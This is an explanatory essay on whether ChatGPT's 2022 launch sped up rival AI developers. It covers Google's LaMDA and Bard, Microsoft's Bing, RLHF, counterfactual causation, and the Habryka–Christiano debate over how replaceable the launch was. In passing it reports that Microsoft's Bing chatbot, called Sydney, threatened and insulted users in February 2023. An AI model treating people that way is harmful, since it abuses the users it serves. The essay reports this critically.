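# Did ChatGPT's launch accelerate rival AI developers?

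## What happened, and what "accelerated" could mean

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed messages in ordinary prose. Within four months Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, a smaller company started by former OpenAI employees, were all offering chatbots to at least part of the public, and journalists were writing about a race. Whether OpenAI caused that race or only released its chatbot before the others depends partly on what the other companies already had under way. It also depends on what "accelerate" means, since a company can release a product sooner without getting better at building AI.

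### November 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI played the launch down. OpenAI (2022) offered ChatGPT free during a "research preview" and said it wanted to get feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. On launch day Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as "an early demo of what's possible", in a thread that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) later reproduced.

Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that more than a million people tried the chatbot in its first five days, a mark that took Facebook ten months to reach. By early February 2023, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted by the Khaleej Times.

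On 21 December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Google's management had responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red", an emergency reordering of priorities, and moving staff onto new AI products. On 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive announced a chatbot called Bard, opened it to "trusted testers" and promised wider access within weeks (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). The next day Microsoft (2023) launched a chat version of its search engine, Bing, as a limited preview with a waitlist.

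On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind ChatGPT, to paying subscribers (Capelouto, 2023, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*). The same day, Anthropic opened its chatbot, Claude, to more customers after some months of closed testing (Anthropic, 2023, *Introducing Claude*). On 21 March, Google invited the public in the United States and Britain to sign up for its chatbot, Bard (Hsiao and Collins, 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*).

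All of this came after ChatGPT, which is the main reason people suspect that ChatGPT caused it. The order of events is weak evidence, though. The products came out close together, but at least some of the underlying models predated ChatGPT's launch. Bard ran on a slimmed-down version of LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had unveiled two years earlier. GPT-4 was nearly ready in mid-November, about two weeks before OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. And Microsoft's chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI, so it was less a rival's response than another product built on OpenAI's work.

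### What ChatGPT was

ChatGPT, too, was largely older technology. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI had finished training the model, part of its GPT-3.5 series, in early 2022. A raw language model continues whatever text it is given, which often isn't what the user wants, so OpenAI tuned this one with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.

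To tune the model, OpenAI first had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. It mixed these conversations with the data it had used for InstructGPT, an earlier model tuned to follow instructions, and trained the new model to imitate the combined data. Then the trainers chatted with the new model. OpenAI picked some of the model's messages at random, had it generate several alternatives to each, and asked the trainers to rank them. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a separate program that estimates how well people would like a given reply. Finally, it adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher with the reward model. It repeated this process several times.

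OpenAI had trained InstructGPT with almost the same procedure as ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, added that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw technical ability between the models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* also covered davinci-003, a closely related GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had likewise trained with RLHF and that developers could use the week ChatGPT launched.

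So a programmer with an OpenAI account could have used something fairly close to ChatGPT for much of 2022, while everybody else had to wait for a free web page. The dialogue training also made some difference. Liam Fedus, who worked on the system, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect, and Schulman thought the chatbot was quicker to grasp what a user meant. These gains in usefulness presumably helped ChatGPT spread, but they didn't amount to a new level of capability, and nobody at OpenAI presented them as one.

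Other companies could therefore learn little from the launch about how to build a better model, but they could learn that tens of millions of people would use a chatbot that regularly made things up. A company that learns this will first reconsider what it sells and how much it spends. Any effect on research has to come later, through changes in funding and staffing.

OpenAI's staff had not expected so much demand. Willison (2023) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that employees bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. *The Verge* instead describes a poll on the company's internal chat, in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 and colleagues dismissed one suggestion of a million as wildly optimistic. Both accounts rely on what employees remembered a year or two later, and they conflict unless there were two contests. In both,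 though, nearly everybody guessed too low by a factor of ten or more, which fits Altman's remark in January 2023, quoted in Kahn's article, that he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything".

They had some reason to guess low. About 50 friends and relatives of the team had tried a prototype, and Fedus recalled that roughly one in ten of them used it every day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that test users hadn't known what they were supposed to talk to it about. If people who had been using it for months could not foresee its audience, managers at Google are unlikely to have made a better forecast. It is still unclear how soon those managers would have found out some other way. Some OpenAI executives hurried the launch because they feared that another company's chatbot would come first.

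### What would have happened otherwise

To say that the launch accelerated something is to compare what happened with a counterfactual, what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022. Philosophers have tried to base a theory of causation on such comparisons. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Menzies and Beebee 2024), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the basic test for whether an event c caused an event e: "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". In the best-known version, which David Lewis published in 1973, one decides whether such a sentence is true by considering possible worlds that are as similar as possible to the actual one.

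The right comparison is with a world that matches ours until mid-November 2022, when OpenAI's executives decide against a quick release of ChatGPT. In that world, GPT-4 is still almost finished, and OpenAI still plans to release it in early 2023 with a few chatbots so that people can try it. Google still has LaMDA, and Anthropic is still working on Claude. Imagining a 2023 with no chatbots at all removes much more than one launch, and so gives ChatGPT far too much credit.

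An action is counterfactually neutral for an outcome if that outcome would have been the same without it. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done much the same thing, and how soon. Suppose another company would have released a free chatbot of similar quality in May 2023. OpenAI's launch would then be highly replaceable, with a delay of about five months. It would be neutral for whether the public had such a chatbot by the end of 2023, but it would have changed whether students had one for their essays in January 2023. A claim that a launch was neutral is therefore incomplete without an outcome and a date.

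By the simple counterfactual test of causation, an action makes a difference only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test runs into trouble when someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose Anna and Ben share a flat, and the bin lorry comes at eight on Wednesday morning. Anna takes the rubbish out on Tuesday night. Ben, who doesn't trust her to remember, has set an alarm for seven and would have done it himself. The bin was at the kerb because Anna put it there, but the lorry would have emptied it even if she had forgotten, so by the counterfactual test she made no difference. The outcome was overdetermined, meaning that more than one available cause would have been enough to produce it.

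Philosophers often reserve "overdetermination" for causes that operate together, like two stones that hit a window at the same instant, and use "preemption" when one cause produces the outcome before a backup can. The looser usage covers both, because in each case the outcome would still occur if only one of the causes were removed. Hitchcock (2007) reviewed the many attempts to repair the counterfactual theory for such cases and found none entirely satisfactory.

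One of the repairs is still useful. Maudlin (2004) mentions making the effect "very fragile", which means describing it so exactly that the backup could not have produced it at the right time or with the right properties. If the outcome is "the bin was on the kerb at midnight", it did depend on Anna. Similarly, OpenAI's launch very probably made a difference to whether Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, but very probably made none to the less exact outcome that Google released a chatbot at some point in the 2020s. A good part of the disagreement about ChatGPT could come from people describing the outcome with different degrees of precision, so it helps to say which outcomes are at stake.

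### Four things that could have moved

Earlier product releases by rivals are the easiest form of acceleration to see, because release dates are public. A company can also change them quickly, since it may already have a working model that it is holding back for fear of errors or damage to its reputation. An earlier release is therefore weak evidence of technical progress, as the company may have released in February the same model it would otherwise have released in September.

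Rivals could also have changed their spending and staffing, for example by reassigning employees, as Google reportedly did that December, or by hiring more people and buying more computer chips. These changes could speed up research or slow it down. A bigger budget pays for larger training runs, but a researcher who works for six months on getting a chatbot ready for the public isn't working on the next model during that time.

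A launch can also increase the number of developers. By showing that customers exist, it can draw in founders and investors who would otherwise have stayed out or come in later. These newcomers may matter more in the long run than Google moving a few months faster, because each one goes on hiring and training models for years and makes every other developer more replaceable.

The last is frontier capability, the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is the one that bears on when much more advanced AI arrives, and it is the hardest to connect to the launch. GPT-4, for example, had already been through months of testing and fine-tuning when ChatGPT went online, although its release fifteen weeks later, in March 2023, looked like a leap. If the launch moved the frontier, it must have done so through later models, as a result of the budgets and the newcomers.

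Evidence about one of these quantities doesn't support a conclusion about the others without further argument. ChatGPT could have brought Bard's release forward by half a year and raised spending across the industry without changing when the first human-level AI arrives. Or Bard might have appeared that spring anyway, while the new money changed the timing of everything after it.

### Six months sooner, or faster for good

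"Accelerated" has a further ambiguity, which applies to all four. An event may make something happen earlier without changing the later rate of progress, or it may permanently raise that rate, so that the gap from the counterfactual path keeps growing. The philosopher Toby Ord calls these "advancements" and "speed-ups" in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he applies the distinction to human progress as a whole and argues that people who talk of speeding up progress mainly have advancements in mind. On a graph such as the one in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, a one-year advancement shifts the curve a year to the left, while a speed-up makes it steeper.

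Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability would have risen by 10 points a year without the launch, starting from zero in November 2022. In one scenario, the launch prompts a single burst of work that adds six months of progress, and then the old rate resumes. In the other, there is no burst, but the rate rises permanently to 11 points a year.

| Years after November 2022 | No launch | Brought forward six months | Lasting speed-up of a tenth |
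|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| 20 | 200 | 205 | 220 |

The burst looks like much the bigger event after one year, but after ten years the faster rate has produced more progress. The burst brings a milestone at 100 points forward by six months, while the faster rate brings it forward by about eleven. For a milestone at 200 points, the burst still saves six months, but the faster rate saves nearly twenty-two.

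A lead can also shrink. Suppose the launch put a developer six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If progress later has to wait for a new generation of chips, the developer could lose that lead, because without the launch it would have reached the same point by the time the chips arrived. The launch would then have affected AI development in 2023 but not in 2030.

Real capability has no agreed scale and does not rise in a straight line, and nobody can observe the values in the no-launch column. Even with a perfect scale, a single measurement at five years could not distinguish a one-off burst from a permanent change of pace, because both scenarios stand at 55 in that row. One would need to know how fast progress was before and after the launch, and how fast it would have been without it.

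## Three views: a race set off, a race already coming, and a speed-up worth having

People who watched the launch closely disagree about what it did. Some think OpenAI set off a race in which every developer became less careful. Others think the race was coming anyway, and that OpenAI at most started it a few months early. Still others, including OpenAI's leaders, welcome early releases because the public gets to know AI while it is still weak. One person can believe parts of all three views, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, came close to doing so in a single interview.

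### A race set off

*Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, makes the best-known case against the launch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023, when Toner was also on OpenAI's board, and it reportedly displeased Sam Altman. The paper is about "costly signals", statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. Any company can promise to be careful, so outsiders have more reason to believe the promise if breaking it would hurt the company.

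One of Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's case studies concerns the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks. Researchers thought well of the document, but it was a weaker sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety than it might have been, because ChatGPT, released four months earlier, overshadowed it. OpenAI had presumably seen no need to test ChatGPT's safety in such detail, because its customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely. But the public's enthusiasm for ChatGPT alarmed the big technology companies, which tried to speed up or bypass their internal safety and ethics reviews to avoid falling behind. The three wrote of the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot.

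The harm in this account is carelessness. If Google had released Bard six months early after all its usual checks, the three would have had little to complain about. They worried about a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards for fear that the others will. Hassabis described the mechanism at Stanford in 2026, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. Making a product safer takes time, so a company that skips the work gains an advantage over one that does it. Hassabis called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a slower pace but nobody wants to be the only one to slow down. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, had complained in 2023 of "toxic competition" and of products released before anyone fully understood them.

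It is less clear how far standards fell. In an early report that January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) drew on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. It reported that Meta's staff had circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, and that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews. *Decoding Intentions* later described the green lane as a fast track that Google had already created. Even if Google had created it, shorter reviews may have been less thorough or may only have involved less waiting. The employees' accounts show that there was pressure to hurry, but not that Google or Meta released something it would otherwise have judged unsafe.

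Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, was more concerned about money. In January 2023, he guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He attributed part of this to the "arms race" ChatGPT had sparked between Google and Microsoft, and part to the rise in OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, the training on people's ratings that OpenAI had used to tune it.

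Habryka also denied that the success was overdetermined. Habryka argued that in the year and a half since GPT-3, the model on which ChatGPT's predecessors were built, no other laboratory had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens the argument. But DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, so OpenAI's method was less exclusive than Habryka supposed.

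Habryka also worried about the number of companies in the race, and thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the heads of the existing AI laboratories and would be harder for governments to regulate once they had committed themselves. Another participant in the discussion replied that huge companies often welcome rules that they can afford and their smaller competitors can't, and thought that a run of startling AI products might also frighten the public into supporting regulation. Both effects are plausible, and neither side offered evidence about which would be larger.

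About five months after the launch, Google's Hassabis told the writer Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". The remark appears in a review of Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which also quotes Mallaby's view that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. The review attributes OpenAI's own hurry to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. If the review is right, at least one company was already racing before ChatGPT's launch.

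Hassabis has since said several times that he would have preferred another path. "I'd rather it would have stayed more of a scientific level," he said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), which also linked ChatGPT's success to a frenzy among investors. At Stanford he called the present competition perhaps the most ferocious ever. He would ideally have had the best scientists work together and check each step, in a project like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, might then have come ten years later.

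Hassabis was comparing the actual world with one in which the leading researchers cooperate, not claiming that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by ten years. Cancelling the launch would not have created that world, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Google would still have been separate organisations with separate ambitions. He also traced the change less to ChatGPT than to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They handled language far better than he had expected, which made AI a commercial technology that companies could improve with engineering and money. Any well-funded laboratory could have made the same discovery, and several already had.

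Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023. Fortune (2023) reported his view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology. He told *The New York Times* that this was true until the previous year, but that Microsoft had since threatened Google's main business by adding a chatbot to Bing. Google was now racing to release the same kind of product in response, he said, and he worried that the competition might be impossible to stop.

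Hinton blamed Bing more than ChatGPT, and Hassabis's remark about tanks referred partly to Microsoft. Bing's chatbot ran on a newer OpenAI model that existed before ChatGPT went online. If Microsoft would have released the chatbot in February 2023 even without ChatGPT, Google would still have faced much of the pressure that Hinton and Hassabis described, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's actual launch. If Microsoft acted because it had seen how many people used ChatGPT, then ChatGPT's launch also led to the Bing release.

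### Already on its way

Habryka made these claims in a reply to Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop RLHF and used to lead AI safety work at OpenAI. They were arguing about whether RLHF research had done more harm than good, so Christiano was defending his own past work. He thought it reasonable to call ChatGPT's launch "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but disagreed with Habryka about the size of its effect.

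Christiano argued that language models had improved a great deal since GPT-3 without most people noticing, and that ChatGPT made such an impression because it suddenly exposed the gap between what people believed and what the models could do. Because anyone could already try the models, and they were getting better, he thought the gap would have closed "sooner or later", if not in November 2022 then probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI did that in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT.

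On this view, Christiano suggested asking how many dollars the launch had moved, and how far forward in time. As an illustration, if the launch raised the industry's spending by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect fifteen weeks later, the launch would have added a little under $3 billion in total, rather than $10 billion every year. The result depends heavily on Christiano's date, however. If the public had needed another two years to notice language models, the same calculation would give $20 billion.

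Habryka doubted that anything else would have closed the gap so easily, because earlier chatbots often produced offensive text and RLHF was the best way to prevent it. Christiano thought that training a model to imitate well-written conversations would have worked nearly as well. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known to some users as Sydney, became notorious for threatening and insulting people. Habryka thought Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and ended up with a product nobody could sell. His argument relied on another commentator's guess about how the model had been trained. It also bears more on the importance of RLHF than on the importance of the launch, because OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 with RLHF too and would have shown it to the public within months even without ChatGPT.

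Christiano also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. He asked how much of the variation in AI investment Habryka would attribute to OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising effectiveness of transformers, or the original release of GPT-3. People could tell a story in which any one of these made an enormous difference. But together, such causes can explain only 100% of the variation, and Christiano suspected that Habryka's approach would add up to 100,000%.

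Habryka argued that the $10 billion figure was plausible. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and supposed that it might vary by about half from year to year. Perhaps half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. The $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount, which Habryka thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

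Christiano replied that he hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. He was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5% in a total that large, and thought the launch had sped things up in other ways too. A third participant thought the totals were inflated. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, and every new employee cost $900,000 including equipment, each company would have to hire about 55,000 people in a year. The same $10 billion would be a much bolder claim if the total were smaller.

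Christiano then corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. He pointed out that the variances of the causes add up to 100%, while the sizes of their effects can add up to more. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, which is roughly how far it tends to land from its average. Suppose that AI investment in a given year has a standard deviation of $100 billion and depends on 100 unrelated causes, each of which pushes it up or down by $10 billion. Each cause has a variance of 10 squared, or 100. Together they have a variance of 10,000, whose square root is 100, which matches the standard deviation of $100 billion. The effects added without regard to direction come to $1,000 billion, but in most years the pushes up and down largely cancel out.

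An effect of $10 billion is therefore quite possible for one launch, and for many other events as well. Christiano's objection still limits how many events can have effects that large, but less strictly. A standard deviation of $100 billion leaves room for 100 independent causes of that size, while $50 billion leaves room for only 25. At one such effect a week, the lower limit would be reached in about six months.

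The sum also assumes that the causes are independent, but several on Christiano's list are not. Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-3 could have existed without OpenAI. A cake needs both flour and an oven, so under the counterfactual test each gets full credit for the cake, and adding the credits together counts the cake twice. Habryka made a similar point that the shares of credit for computer chips and ChatGPT didn't need to add up to 100%. These overlaps are harmless as long as we consider one change at a time, which here is the launch.

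None of this settles how replaceable the launch was. Christiano attributed that disagreement partly to temperament, since he tends to think fundamentals matter more while Habryka sees more contingency. But he thought an event can still have an effect even if something else would have replaced it. When someone argued that his work on RLHF must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway, he answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering. So when he says something was coming anyway, he is making a claim about how much sooner it happened.

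Hinton went further, telling a conference two days after the *Times* published his interview, "It's just inevitable" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, 2023). He reasoned that companies and countries compete, so somebody will develop the technology, and he didn't think Google had done anything wrong by taking part. He had told the *Times* that he took comfort in "the normal excuse" for his life's work, that another researcher would have done it in his place. He evidently knew this was a convenient thought. Others may well have developed neural networks over several decades without him, but it doesn't follow that somebody else would have put a free chatbot online when OpenAI did.

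Current and former Google executives tend to stress that the company already had similar systems when ChatGPT launched. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in 2026 that Google had built systems like today's chatbots well before ChatGPT and had chosen not to release them first (The Free Press Journal, *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai*, 2026). Hassabis also recalled "fairly equivalent systems at the time" in an interview with Cleo Abram (*The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*). Hinton, who had long since left the company, told Business Insider that "Google had big chatbots before other people" (quoted in Business Today, 2025).

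Pichai and Hassabis have an interest in saying that Google wasn't behind, although a critic of the company could agree with them. Their recollections support Christiano's point that the technology didn't depend on OpenAI, but they also support Habryka's case. If Google deliberately kept a chatbot in the laboratory and then rushed to release one after ChatGPT, the launch may have changed the decision that was holding the product back. Hassabis said Google was reluctant because people who build such systems are so aware of the flaws that they don't see how useful others will find them. If he is right, Google might have waited a long time to release a chatbot had ChatGPT not launched.

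### A speed-up worth having

In February 2023, while journalists were writing about the race, OpenAI defended the gradual release of ever more capable systems in an essay called "Planning for AGI and beyond". It argued that people who meet AI in small steps can learn what it does, change their habits and laws, and correct mistakes while the harm is still small. Everyone would have to adapt at once if developers kept AI to themselves until it was very powerful.

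ChatGPT fits this argument rather well. Without it, most people's first conversation with a capable language model might have been with GPT-4. Because OpenAI released the weaker system first, the public encountered the same advance in two steps. Teachers, for instance, had a few months to find out about machine-written essays before OpenAI released GPT-4, which wrote better ones.

Delay can also cause problems later. Christiano thought that holding back RLHF would at best create an "overhang", meaning ability that models already have but nobody is using. The longer people underestimate what AI can do, the more abruptly they have to change their minds when somebody shows them. On this reasoning, the mismatch ChatGPT exposed between what AI could do and what people believed was itself a danger, better removed early. One reader answered that the world could also use the extra time to decide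 not to rush. That is true, but the public would find it hard to debate slowing down a technology it hadn't noticed.

Hassabis, despite his regrets, sees some of these benefits. He told Abram that it is "probably better" for society to experience AI in incremental steps than to be suddenly faced with AGI. Ordinary people can now use systems that are only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, so they can judge what AI can and can't do. Developers also benefit, because no internal test can match what millions of users will try. In the same answer, he complained of a "ferocious commercial pressure race", and he thought AI could have reached the public in many other ways.

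Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who often writes about AI risk, responded to OpenAI's essay in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He accepted that gradual release has advantages but denied that OpenAI was practising it. He argued that a company that really wanted society to adjust would release one system, then wait to release the next until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from the first. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft with Bing in February, and it was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had "even partially adapted" to any of them.

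Waiting until society has fully adapted is a nearly impossible standard. A reader pointed out that society hasn't fully adapted to cars, sugar or social media either, and nobody proposes to wait until it has. But Alexander's complaint still holds under a weaker standard. Small steps help people adapt only if there is some time between them, and the essay gave no reason why the right interval should be the one that suited OpenAI's product schedule.

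Alexander also worried that faster progress would leave researchers less time to learn to control AI. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected that they had overreacted, but if they were right, researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. One researcher had told him that acceleration used to make sense, because there was once almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. Another safety researcher doubted that it had ever made sense, because nobody yet understood the inner workings of much older systems. These complaints are about OpenAI's work as a whole, and ChatGPT's launch can account for only part of any speed-up.

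OpenAI has kept to its position. In March 2025 it again described the road to AGI as continuous and recommended "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases a system, watches how people use it and improves the safety measures. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had released that model in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version and ending with the largest nine months later. So in 2022, besides a sudden public launch or secrecy, the company also had the option of a slower, staged release like GPT-2's.

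### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how far a few months of public experience can make up for a hurried safety review, but a good deal of it is about facts, such as what Google planned before the launch. Four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to let people generate text in bulk without controls, "not at this stage" (Fortune, 2023). If that was settled policy, the launch probably overturned it, but if Google already meant to release a chatbot in the spring, the launch gave it a difficult few months and made little difference to its plans.

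Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) judged that Google's internal progress had matched or exceeded OpenAI's. ITPro reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI business, has said Google very nearly launched first. But Christiano's argument doesn't depend on Google. It requires only that some developer, possibly OpenAI itself, would have had a model good enough to surprise the public and been willing to release it. The sooner that would have happened, the less blame or credit OpenAI deserves for releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.

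Testing Habryka's fears about new companies and new money requires a different kind of evidence. Google and Microsoft were already rich and already working on AI, so the launch could at most redirect them. A founder who started a company because of ChatGPT, or an investor who had never before paid for a training run, would have added people or money to the field. We would need to know whether the launch brought them in or they were coming anyway, and whether they would have entered a few months later after trying GPT-4.

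That leaves timelines, the field's term for estimates of when AI will reach some advanced level. Those who regret the launch and those who welcome it can be compared by how much time they think society has to adapt, which is the benefit OpenAI claims. That time runs from the day the public notices AI to the day very powerful AI arrives. The launch made the first date earlier, by about fifteen weeks if Christiano is right about GPT-4, and may have made the second earlier too. If powerful AI will come five weeks sooner because of the launch, society gained ten weeks to prepare, but if it will come thirty weeks sooner, society lost fifteen. Christiano and Habryka both estimated that shift in weeks, so the launch could have either lengthened or shortened the time to prepare.

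## What Google did after the launch, and what it had planned before

Google had a capable chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT and passed up several chances to release it. After November 2022, the main change was that the company became more willing to let people use one. A chief executive can make that kind of change much faster than they can redirect a research programme.

### A chatbot that few people could use

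Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project in about 2018. By 2020, when Google first described it in a research paper, he and his colleagues had trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They wanted to let at least some outsiders use it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because it fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. His account appears in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Fox Business. Other people familiar with the project described further refusals in the same report.

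Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, Pichai presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and then as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had put the examples together only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai, so the announcement was hardly the first step in a planned product launch.

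De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives did not go as far as a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay, without promising to release anything. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released its own chatbots to the public the following year. Shazeer later said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

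Google may have come closer to a public release in 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered releasing a version at its May conference but dropped the idea when his conclusions began to cause controversy internally. Google fired him that year and has said that his concerns lacked merit. Lemoine has an obvious interest in saying he changed the company's plans, but if he is right, Google was considering a public release six months before ChatGPT launched.

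When ChatGPT launched, outsiders could try LaMDA only in AI Test Kitchen, an experimental app that Google had opened to a small number of people. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) noted that the app's three demonstrations were all much narrower than ChatGPT's open-ended conversations. By most accounts, LaMDA itself was nearly as capable as ChatGPT, and Grant and Metz wrote that it could rival OpenAI's chatbot.

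A Google spokesman told the *Journal* that a good model is still some way from a good product. People who had used tools built on LaMDA said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. The novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant from Google's researchers before ChatGPT came out and soon found it of little use. He told *Fortune* in February 2023 that such systems raised his expectations and then disappointed him in "a thousand little ways". Millions of people used ChatGPT even though it had the same faults.

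### Caution, or protecting search

Before ChatGPT's launch, several episodes had left Google's executives wary that a public demonstration of a chatbot could harm the company's reputation and its search business, which supplied most of its revenue. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, said publicly that the company had fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google denied. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed publicly that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

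The search business gave Google another reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and much of that depended on people clicking on links. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who was building a rival technology, told Grant and Metz that if Google answered every query perfectly, nobody would have a reason to click on an ad. Google's executives also worried about website owners, who would lose visitors if a chatbot summarised their pages.

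These motives were disputed in court in 2023, when the US Justice Department took Google to trial for monopolising search. Google's executives testified that the company had been slow and cautious because the technology was so powerful. The government's lawyers argued that Google had been far ahead in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and had held it back for fear of losing its monopoly. As evidence, they pointed to how quickly Google released AI tools once Microsoft began competing in the field, according to The Star's *Google walks tightrope on AI in search antitrust trial* (2023).

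The two explanations lead to different guesses about what Google would have done without ChatGPT. If Google was waiting for a safe and accurate chatbot, it would have released one when the technology was good enough, regardless of what its rivals did. If it was protecting search, it would have waited until someone threatened search, then quickly released whatever it had.

Google's conduct in early 2023 fits the second pattern better. When it announced Bard, it told the *Journal* that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much excitement about the technology, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA had presumably improved since the summer, but the company was describing a change in what it would accept. In the 2024 ruling in the search case, quoted by Mondaq, the judge called generative AI "perhaps the clearest example of competition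 advancing search quality". Still, the two motives are hard to separate. A company with more to lose from a scandal has reason to be more careful, and its managers can sincerely believe that they are waiting for safety reasons.

### The first three weeks

At a company-wide meeting in early December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had already had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. He also said that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". Pichai told staff that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" in the use of AI for conversation and search. Gizmodo concluded that Google did not plan to rush the release of its models.

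The meeting took place after ChatGPT had become a sensation, so it cannot show what Google intended in November, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that the company already had a launch in mind. Pichai named a year and a general direction, but neither he nor Dean promised a chatbot.

Internally, Google was moving faster than those answers implied. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, a panel of executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council met to review the company's AI projects. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features, according to a slide presentation that *The New York Times* obtained and described in a report carried by Deccan Herald that January.

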